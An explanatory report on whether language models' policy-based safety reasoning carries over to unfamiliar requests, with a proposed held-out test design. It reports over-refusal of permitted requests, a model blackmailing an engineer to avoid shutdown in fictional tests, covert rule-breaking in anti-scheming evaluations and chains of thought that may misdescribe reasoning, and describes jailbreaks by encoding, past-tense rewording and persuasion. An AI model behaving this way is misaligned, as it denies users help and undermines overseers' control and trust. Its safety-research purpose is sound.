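# Does a language model's safety reasoning carry over to new kinds of request?

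## What safety reasoning is and what counts as a new kind of request

Safety reasoning is the text a language model writes, before it answers or acts, to work out whether and how to meet a request. Some developers train their models to write this text based on a written policy. This training covers only a sample of the requests that people will later make, so much of its value depends on how the model handles requests unlike that sample.

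### How developers make a chat model safe

Developers first train a language model to predict how passages from an enormous collection of documents continue. During this stage, called pretraining, the model picks up grammar, facts, program code and many languages. It does not yet consistently answer questions, let alone refuse some of them.

Later stages supply those habits. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full sequence for an openly documented model: pretraining, midtraining (further training on documents, before the example responses), an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining*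 (2026) reuses the fine-tuning and preference stages and reports that they contain 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. The examples include 10,957 from CoCoNot, a safety dataset, and 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of chats.

Much safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but they do so unevenly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that compliance with harmful requests ranged from 8% for one small Llama model to 38% for a Qwen model with reasoning switched on. Refusal rates also varied by harm category, with models refusing 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of those for specialised advice.

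Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, is also a failure. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Anthropic's models in *Claude's Constitution* that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or subject to a justified exception. The models refused in 75.4% of cases. In most cases (57.5%) they engaged with the reason the rule had lost its force but still declined to help. Over-refusal matters for the rest of this report because a model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would get a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful requests.

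Developers write down the behaviour they want in a specification, which some call a constitution or model spec. OpenAI's has a small set of hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. Anthropic's relies more on the model's judgment. Askell and colleagues give the reason that rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and they expect judgment plus a few well-explained rules to generalise better than unexplained constraints. Experiments can test this prediction about training.

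A specification can guide the people who write and score training examples without the model ever reading it. Reasoning models made a more direct use possible. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it produces the first word of its reply. A reasoning model such as o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this text influences the decision in four open models. When they fixed a particular chain of thought, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less between attempts. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method uses this influence by training a model to recall its specification and reason over it before answering.

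The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining training with protections at deployment and monitoring afterwards. These other safeguards also have gaps, and only the model's own behaviour is present wherever the model is used.

### Why developers depend on carry-over

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the company's models do not fully match its specification. One is that real use produces a long tail of situations, and training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit for Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Developers therefore rely on carry-over, in which safety training on some kinds of request causes safe behaviour on kinds it did not include. Safe behaviour on an apparently new request is not carry-over if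 similar requests were in the model's training data, or if the model would have behaved safely without any safety training.

A subtler reason on OpenAI's list is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong on requests where those reasons lead to a different output. For example, one model might refuse because a request would help someone build a bomb, and another because the word "bomb" appears. If the training set were full of blunt requests for bombs, nobody could tell the two models apart. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found something similar. It traced the weakness of plain refusal training on out-of-distribution attacks, meaning attacks different in kind from the training examples, to a reliance on superficial shortcuts. It also found that drawing several answers to the same attack and keeping the best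 improved safety markedly as the number of answers grew. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but did not use it reliably, so the researchers trained models to reason about each request.

### Four ways for a request to be new

Requests can differ from the training examples in subject. Suppose a developer's safety examples cover weapons, fraud and harassment, and a user asks for a plan to fake the results of a clinical trial. The harm category is new, though the language and the setting are ordinary. How new it is depends partly on how one defines the categories, since faking results is a kind of fraud.

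A request can be new only in its language or encoding, as when a user asks in Zulu or a simple cipher about weapons, which training covered. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a user sent o1 an enciphered request about payments that the police could not trace. In its chain of thought, o1 deciphered the request, compared it with the policy and concluded that it must refuse.

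A request can also be new in the way it lets the model act. An agent is a model that works through tools such as a browser, email or code, and each structured command it issues is a tool call. A chat model asked how to empty a stranger's bank account only has to write a refusal, but an agent with access to the account, told to move the money, has to refrain from making the tool call. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. They hold this gap largely responsible for the model's conduct in fictional tests, where it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody in those tests had asked for blackmail, but the opportunity came up during a task.

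The last kind of novelty is a new combination of familiar parts. For example, a man asks an agent to find a woman's new address and send her flowers. Both tasks are routine, but his emails include a court order forbidding him to contact her. No single part would concern a careful assistant, which would see the harm only by considering the tasks and the court order together.

Real requests can be new in several of these ways at once. For example, a request might involve a new category of harm, be written in Zulu, and require the model to use tools. If a model fails on such a request, the failure alone does not show which change caused it.

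### Knowing a rule, recognising a case, acting on it

"The model's safety training carried over" can mean at least three things. If a rule forbids helping people invade others' privacy, and a user asks for help filming a visitor in secret, it can mean that the model can state the rule, that it recognises that the request falls under the rule, or that it declines to help. Training may succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

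*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work from a first-person view, contains almost exactly this request. One model, Gemini, identified the harmful intent, the target, the method and the loss of privacy, and then proposed hiding the camera "among the potted plants". Another, Baichuan, briefly refused, but judged the request harmless on separate probe questions. Across all the models, those that understood a request refused it 50.2% of the time, about twice the rate for the rest, so understanding helps but doesn't guarantee refusal. Refusals like Baichuan's are suspect because whatever triggered them may well be absent from the next request of the same type.

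Knowledge of the rule is the easiest of the three to check and probably the least informative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to recite its constitution perfectly without following it.

A model can give a harmful answer because it fails to recognise that a rule applies, or because it recognises this but fails to act on it. Its chain of thought may show which happened. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for spotting harmful behaviour in reasoning text, distinguishes the two. In what it calls constraint reframing, the model recasts a request as fictional, educational or hypothetical and concludes that the rule does not apply, which is a failure of recognition. In other cases, the reasoning includes the fact that the guidelines prohibit the response, but the model overrides them, which is a failure to act. The remedies presumably differ. More practice at classifying unusual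 requests might help with reframing, but would do little for a model that has already classified the request correctly.

Models that recognize a harm may still help with it, and how often they do varies widely by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on whether they identified a harm and whether they still gave harmful guidance. They did both in 4% of cases about trafficking, 53% of those about scientific fraud and 79% of those about surveillance. For example, a model may describe a surveillance system as a violation of civil liberties and then supply the design.

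Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models scenarios from a simulated workplace in which a policy forbade an action that was technically possible. In one version of each scenario the model had to label the action ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it had to choose among possible tool calls. In some scenarios a model correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the blocked action. A simple statistical classifier fitted to the models' internal activity during judgment could still pick out unsafe cases during action, so the information had not been lost. The researchers then altered the internal activity directly. Changes that pushed the judgment firmly towards BLOCK had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on action preference as changes aimed at the action. The study measured preferences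 among a few listed tool calls in models of moderate size, and an agent that reasons at length before a real task might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that judges safety correctly will also act safely.

The four kinds of novelty test these abilities differently. When a harm category is new, the model may have no specific rule to recall and must derive one from a general principle. Unfamiliar encodings and scattered combinations of facts mostly test whether the model recognizes the harm. Tool use mainly tests how the model acts. These pairings are only rough, since an agent may also fail to recognize that a tool call counts as harm.

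### The problem in its first form

Researchers described the gap between ability and safety before reasoning models existed. The models in the two studies below are from 2023 and 2024, and later sections cover developments since then.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to avoid, kept working. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt can set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. A request that relies on one of those abilities gets a competent answer that doesn't take safety into account.

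Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. On 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% when asked plainly and to 34% when both request and reply were in Base64. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the figures were 0% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly could not follow the encoded requests. Since greater capability had created the vulnerability, Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix it and might make it worse. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard.

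The study's most quoted figures are higher. For every one of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. On a further 317 prompts, where the researchers ran only the three strongest attacks, the rates were 96% and 99% respectively. These figures assume a persistent attacker who can try several methods, many of which exploited competing objectives, so they do not measure mismatched generalization by itself. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed while other attacks succeeded, which suggests that the training did not carry over to those other attacks. However, Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training data, and they acknowledged that their confirmation of the explanation was indirect.

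Putting a harmful request in the past tense is a far more ordinary change than encoding it, but it can also get a model to answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword 100 harmful requests from ten categories as questions about how people did these things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones on a single try. With 20 rewordings per request, at least one succeeded for 88% of the requests as judged by GPT-4, or 65% as judged by a stricter judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% under the same 20-try procedure. The rewording worked less well on harassment and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be because such requests contain telltale words. If so, some refusals of the direct requests also depended on wording.

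Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded similar rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals in the mix, the success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. Refusal thus spread readily from some past-tense requests to others, although it had not spread from present to past tense. The researchers suspect that models represent the tenses differently inside, whereas they map different languages onto much the same concepts, but they did not test this.

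They also tried the early reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained on its usage policies. With 20 rewordings, o1-preview answered 78% of the requests and o1-mini 84%. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included an acknowledgment that the question might be harmful, but the model answered because the matter was historical. The answers tended to be less specific than those of ordinary chat models, and both figures fell to 50% under the stricter judge. OpenAI's input filters, a separate safeguard, also caught fewer past-tense requests, stopping 27% of them compared with 78% of the present-tense ones.

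## How models are trained to reason from a written safety policy

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, to correct two faults it saw in earlier safety training. Ordinary chat models have to answer immediately, even when a request is delicate, and they have to infer the developer's standards from a large set of labelled examples without reading the standards. OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of the standards and trained them to reason about it before answering.

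### The training recipe

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI also needs a set of prompts, each labelled with a safety category such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and a specification for each category.

Suppose a prompt asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing. OpenAI puts the privacy specification in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A judge model that can also see the specification scores each result, and OpenAI discards those with low scores.

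OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts of the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them. The model learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's message alone. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model responds to more safety prompts, and the same judge, still with access to the specification, supplies the reward.

People write the specifications but don't have to write or label example answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who describe the full method, argue that this will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label their answers. When they removed parts of the training to see what each contributed, they found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning.

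Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that OpenAI selects examples for the quality of their reasoning only during fine-tuning. As a precaution, it leaves the chain of thought out of the scoring during reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. OpenAI raised a related concern in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and said it therefore could not train policy compliance onto it. The fine-tuning stage fits poorly with that statement, since it trains the model on reasoning chosen for how well it applies a policy.

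### Why removing the policy forces recall

If the specification stayed in the prompt, the model could learn simply to look up the relevant rule. Write *x* for the request, *S* for the specification, *c* for the chain of thought and *y* for the answer. The model generates its examples with the specification present, so they come from the distribution p(*c*, *y* | *S*, *x*). Fine-tuning then minimises

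−log p(*c*, *y* | *x*),

in which *S* no longer appears. Suppose *c* includes the sentence "the privacy rules forbid helping someone monitor another adult in secret". The model can no longer copy this from the prompt. To make the sentence probable, it has to store the content of the rule in its parameters and connect it with requests like *x*. Researchers call this technique context distillation.

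Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tested whether training a safety policy into a model works better than putting it in the prompt. They used ordinary chat models and did not require them to reason in writing. Their method uses two copies of a model: a teacher that receives the policy and the request, and a student that receives only the request and writes a response. Training then shifts the student's probabilities for each successive word towards the teacher's. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 62% of the time before training, 33% with the policy in the prompt and 12% after training. Putting the policy in the prompt also cut the model's score on XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal, from 94% to 85%, while the trained model scored 89%. Training a policy into a model can therefore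 work better than putting it in the prompt, and the model does not have to learn to reason about the policy in writing.

OpenAI shows the model the specification for each prompt's category, so at this stage the model can learn to recall detailed rules only for the categories covered in training. If a request involved a harm outside those categories, the model would have to extend a rule from a related category or rely on a general habit of working out what its policies imply.

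### The ciphered request, step by step

In an example from o1 that OpenAI published, the user asks a question about payment enciphered in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user asks for a reply in plain text and tells the model not to print the deciphered message.

In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the cipher letter by letter (J becomes W, u becomes h). The user wants a payment method for a pornographic website, "something untraceable so the cops can't find me". Applying its policy, o1 reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggests something illegal, so it classes the request as one for help with wrongdoing. It then reasons that following the instruction to complete the request in plain text would mean giving the forbidden advice. It concludes that the user chose the cipher to get around the policy,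 and refuses in one sentence.

In the example, the model recalls a rule, recognises that a disguised request falls under it, and acts accordingly. Reasoning might help with new encodings in particular because, once the model has written out the question in English, the rest of the task resembles its training. This is a single example that OpenAI selected, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. OpenAI measured that in a separate test on encoded and non-English prompts.

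### How the method differs from Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also starts from written principles and replaces human labels with a model's own judgment. For example, a model might compare two answers against a principle and label one as better. Training then uses the label but not the text of the principle. OpenAI argues that the trained model therefore has to infer the standard from many such labels, which takes more data and produces less accurate boundaries between what it should and shouldn't do.

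A model is less likely to learn shortcuts, such as reacting to the word "bomb", from examples that spell out the reasoning than from labels. This holds only if the model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes.

Astral Codex Ten describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, and defends the seemingly circular idea that a model can teach itself morality. Its analogy is the occultist Aleister Crowley, who trained himself to stop saying "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he did. He could already tell when he broke the rule, so he only needed to change his behaviour. Similarly, a model that can pass university mathematics tests can understand a list of rules well enough to judge whether it followed them. The argument is weaker for unfamiliar requests, where the model may struggle to tell whether a rule applies, and would reward the wrong answer if it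 missed the harm.

### Results for o1 and its successors

The first published results compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, a chat model. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84 when OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. On OpenAI's harder tests of harmful prompts, safe responses rose from 71% with GPT-4o to 93% with o1-preview. The gain was much larger for exploitative sexual content (48% to 95%) than for severe harassment (85% to 90%). Over-refusal also fell, with compliance on the harmless prompts in XSTest rising from 92% to 98%.

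These were large improvements for 2024, but the two models differed in much more than their safety training. Most of the attacks also predated the method. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pointed out that they were designed for models that do not deliberate, and he expected new attacks aimed at the chain of thought. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's success against o1-preview with requests reworded in the past tense shows how much the choice of attack matters. By 2025, the standard tests could no longer distinguish between OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports scores of 0.97 and 0.96 on StrongREJECT, and 1 and 0.99 on human-written jailbreaks.

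OpenAI revised the method for GPT-5 because of a different weakness. Training had taught o3 to sort requests by the user's apparent intent, so a change of wording could change the outcome. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show o3 two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began by asking how to light the compound. It cited the weapons policy in its reasoning about the request it refused, while the excerpt published for the engineering version doesn't mention policy.

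Safe-completion training keeps the fine-tuning recipe but changes what the model has to decide. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse while offering alternatives. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and sets the reward to

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A refusal that refers the user to a licensed professional and the manufacturer's data might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether a response would materially help someone do harm.

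Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 was safe 9 percentage points more often than o3 on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and 10 points more often on malicious prompts. Because GPT-5 was a stronger model in general, the researchers also trained two otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on the ambiguous prompts and about equally safe on the others, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

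The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Judging the output should help with unfamiliar wording, because dangerous instructions are equally dangerous however the user asks for them. The evaluation covered wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and private information, all familiar subjects of OpenAI's policies, so it did not test whether the benefit extends to new categories of harm.

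### Open versions of the method

OpenAI has not released its training data, so outside researchers have built their own versions. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the fine-tuning stage. The researchers gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight harm categories and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answer each request with the matching policy provided. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 on each of safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

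They fine-tuned five models on this small set, which took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. Average safety across four benchmarks rose from 36% to 90% for the smallest model and from 68% to 96% for the largest. Scores on mathematics, coding and science fell by 1.1 points on average. The starting models had acquired their reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and were unusually unsafe, so they had a lot of room to improve. The benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. One of them, WildJailbreak, tests requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, and safety on it rose by 35 points on average. But none of the four tests a deliberately held-out harm category, and the training set spans all eight categories the researchers defined.

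Wang, Qin and colleagues based their version on the finding that refusal-trained models resist disguised requests much better when they get several tries. They had fine-tuned Llama models on plain harmful requests paired with short refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples, and then tried several kinds of attack on them. In their best-of-N sampling, the model answers each attack N times, and the attack succeeds only if all N answers are unsafe. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, with their own method in the last column.

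| Attack | Refusal training, single answer | Refusal training, best of 8 | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning training, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat (prompts shared online) | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher (a pretended secret code) | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

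The sampling result alone is weak evidence that the refusal-trained model has safety knowledge it fails to use. A model with no safety knowledge that refused at random with 10% probability would refuse at least once in 64 tries more than 99% of the time. Running the same procedure on harmless requests disguised in the same ways would show whether the refusal-trained model refuses harmful requests more often.

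The researchers have a second line of evidence, from inside the models. They start from a standard bound on how well a model does when test conditions differ from training conditions:

test error ≤ training error + *d* + λ.

Here *d* is the distance between the training and test requests in the model's internal representations, and λ is error that the model cannot remove. After refusal training, the model's representations of plain harmful requests lay well apart from those of harmless ones, but the disguised attacks were mixed in with the harmless requests. Training error was therefore low, but *d* was large. A larger training set, with about six times as many refusals and twelve times as many helpful examples, made the past-tense attack less successful but the other three attacks more successful.

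Safety Reasoning with Guidelines follows the same pattern as deliberative alignment, but its prompt describes how to reason instead of what to forbid. The guidelines tell GPT-4o to work in steps, reflect on its progress, give its reasoning a safety score between 0 and 1 and base its final response on that score. Judge models keep only examples that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal, and the researchers remove the guidelines before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model's representations of nearly all the attacks were separate from those of harmless requests. A single answer with reasoning from this model was also safer than the best of 64 answers from the refusal-trained model on every attack except persuasion.

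The effect depended on what the reasoning included. In a smaller experiment, step-by-step reasoning without reflection or scoring cut the success of Self Cipher from 50% to 2.5%, but barely changed the success of online jailbreak prompts, at 30% compared with 31.5%. With reflection and scoring added, one model gave its draft a safety score of 0.0 and then produced the harmful answer anyway. The rate for online jailbreak prompts fell below 5% only when the model was required to base its response on the score. The study's helpfulness tests cover mathematics, coding and tool use, so they would not show whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

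In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared detailed safety rules with a short general instruction accompanied by example cases. Adding the detailed rules to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, from 44% to 78%. Using cases instead raised it to 72%. For Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules makes a model focus on the hazards it names at the expense of those it omits. That would seriously hinder carry-over to new harm categories, but they did not test it by holding categories out.

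They then fine-tuned both models on 500 examples. Reasoning from cases was safer under attack than reasoning from rules, though for Deepthought the PAIR figures were almost the same, at 79% with cases and 80% with rules. Training on plain refusals lowered the figure to 51% but made the model much less helpful. On this evidence, training on written reasoning does not always make a model harder to attack than simple refusal training does, and part of its value is that it avoids needless refusals.

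Jin and colleagues' full method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, adds reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model loses a point for complying, gets nothing for refusing without reasons and earns a point for refusing with them. PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 20% on the Llama model but only from 84% to 76% on Deepthought, and both models became slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasons, because Jin and colleagues found that the model usually gave good reasons when it refused. A model that refused every request with a stock explanation would therefore earn the maximum reward in training. To prevent this, the method relies on a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Jin and colleagues did not compare rules with cases under reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's full method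 would have closed the gap.

### The rule-following objection

Even a model that applied its policy perfectly might have the wrong aims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works for what he calls mundane safety, such as refusing forbidden requests, but he would be frightened if a developer made it the main strategy for more capable models. He objects that a model can know the details of a rule without following it as intended. A capable system could obey every sentence of a specification while deceiving people or gathering power in ways the text did not rule out. Mowshowitz compares the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual of regulations. This helps if the person already shares the aims behind the manual and the manual expresses them well, but otherwise more careful thought only makes the person better at doing the wrong thing.

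The training loop adds to his concern. A model generates the examples and a model judges them, and humans check only afterwards, so an error in the starting model or the specification could become entrenched. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) offers some support for this, tracing unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay raises the more practical problem that a rule against causing some harm does not settle what to do when an action has a small chance of causing it, or when every available action breaks some rule. The people writing a specification are most likely to miss such conflicts when they arise in unfamiliar situations.

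Guan and colleagues share part of the worry, acknowledging that advanced models could develop goals their developers did not intend and that the method's success may not last. But they argue that training models to follow today's policies precisely builds the skill of aligning a model with any policy, which would be valuable when the stakes are higher. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, suggesting that the method might work for artificial general intelligence "and beyond".

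An experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a general skill. The PAIR attack succeeded 68% of the time against their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly using invented roles and scenarios. When they put a new guideline about such roles before the request, the rate fell to 14%. The refusal-trained model was defeated 96% of the time with or without the guideline. Training to reason had apparently made the model better at using a rule that its training had not included. But the researchers wrote that rule after seeing which attacks succeeded, which would not be possible for a request that nobody had foreseen.

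Defenders can also reply that a specification can include broad principles or forbid deception outright, rather than only list narrow prohibitions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports far fewer covert actions from models trained on such a specification. This answers the objection that the method can only teach content rules. Mowshowitz's distinction still applies, because a model could reason from a broad principle to gain approval, just as it could from a narrow rule.

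Astral Codex Ten illustrates that possibility with a history teacher who graded pupils on their written reflections about how they had done their homework. The pupils wrote that they had consulted original sources and discovered the complexity of the past, when they had used Wikipedia and hated it. A sufficiently capable model might likewise write a chain of thought that misdescribes how it reached its answer. The essay argues that o1 had not gone that far, because it reasoned less well without its chain of thought, which suggests that its reasoning depended at least partly on the text.

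## How to test requests the training did not cover

The most direct way to test whether safety reasoning carries over to a new kind of request is to train three versions of one model that differ only in their safety data, leave that kind of request out of one version's data, and compare all three on it.

### Choosing and clearing the held-out kind

The tester first picks one way for the requests to differ from the training examples and keeps everything else the same. A test of a new harm category, for example, should use requests that are in English, need no tools and are worded as plainly as the training examples.

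Broader tests are harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to break rules secretly in a narrow set of environments, then ran 26 evaluations that varied both the misconduct and the setting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the fall may reflect evaluation awareness. A fall that large is good evidence that some of the training carried over, but the remaining failures could come from either the new misconduct or the new setting.

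Next, the tester removes every training example that belongs to the held-out kind, whatever its label. For example, a request to "write malware that steals personal data" concerns both malware and privacy. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) excluded such requests when testing whether disabling the parameters behind harmful answers about malware also reduced privacy violations. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Claude and Gemini to check 700 candidate harassment examples for chemical or biological content, and removed two examples. The tester also needs to search the ordinary helpful examples, because a large collection of chats may well include refusals.

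In deliberative alignment, the safety policy may still cover a category that was held out of the training requests. The test then measures whether the model can apply a rule it has never practised. If the tester deletes the part of the policy that covers the category, the model has to work out a rule from related ones. Both abilities are worth testing, but testers should report which one they tested.

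### The three models

The comparison needs a model with no safety training, a full-coverage model trained on every kind of request in the test, and a held-out model whose training lacks one kind. The last two should be trained on the same number of safety examples, because otherwise the held-out model might do worse only because it had less safety training.

Del Pinal and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow instructions without any safety data. They made a full-coverage version by fine-tuning it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples spread across the usual harm categories. For a held-out version, they replaced the 500 safety examples with 500 about harassment alone. This test is harsher than leaving out a single category because it leaves out all but one. They repeated the procedure with four constitutions, each based on a different ethical outlook,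 such as virtue ethics. Their examples contain improved answers but no chain of thought, so the study is more useful as a guide to running the comparison than as evidence of how far written reasoning carries over.

### Harmless counterparts

All three models then receive the same harmful requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them. If the held-out category is chemical weapons, a harmless request might ask how inspectors verify that a country has destroyed its stockpile. Ordinary questions about cooking would not reveal whether a model refuses anything unfamiliar, since such a model would still answer them.

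A high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety even on familiar subjects. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. The safety tests that Del Pinal and colleagues used contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well on them.

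### Checking the judge

Most studies use another language model to decide which responses are harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for its mistakes using a sample of responses that people have labelled. Let *r* be the share of responses the judge flags as harmful, *a* the share of truly harmful responses it flags, and *b* the share of harmless responses it clears. Then

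true harm rate = (*r* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones. If it flags 30% of all responses in a test, the formula gives a true harm rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. With these values, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels would narrow the uncertainty to less than 10 percentage points.

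The human labels should come from the held-out category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than at identifying bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. The sample should be random, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains, and should include responses that the judge cleared. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found accuracy close to chance in many conditions. But people had labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about harm that judges miss.

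Human labellers also disagree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of phone-using agents by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two experts separately classified 158 outputs and agreed on 86% of them. It helps to write the labelling rules and decide how to settle disputes before anyone sees the results.

### The share of the gap closed

Let *N* be the harm rate of the model without safety training, *H* that of the held-out model and *F* that of the full-coverage model, all measured on the held-out kind of request. Then

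share of the gap closed = (*N* − *H*) / (*N* − *F*).

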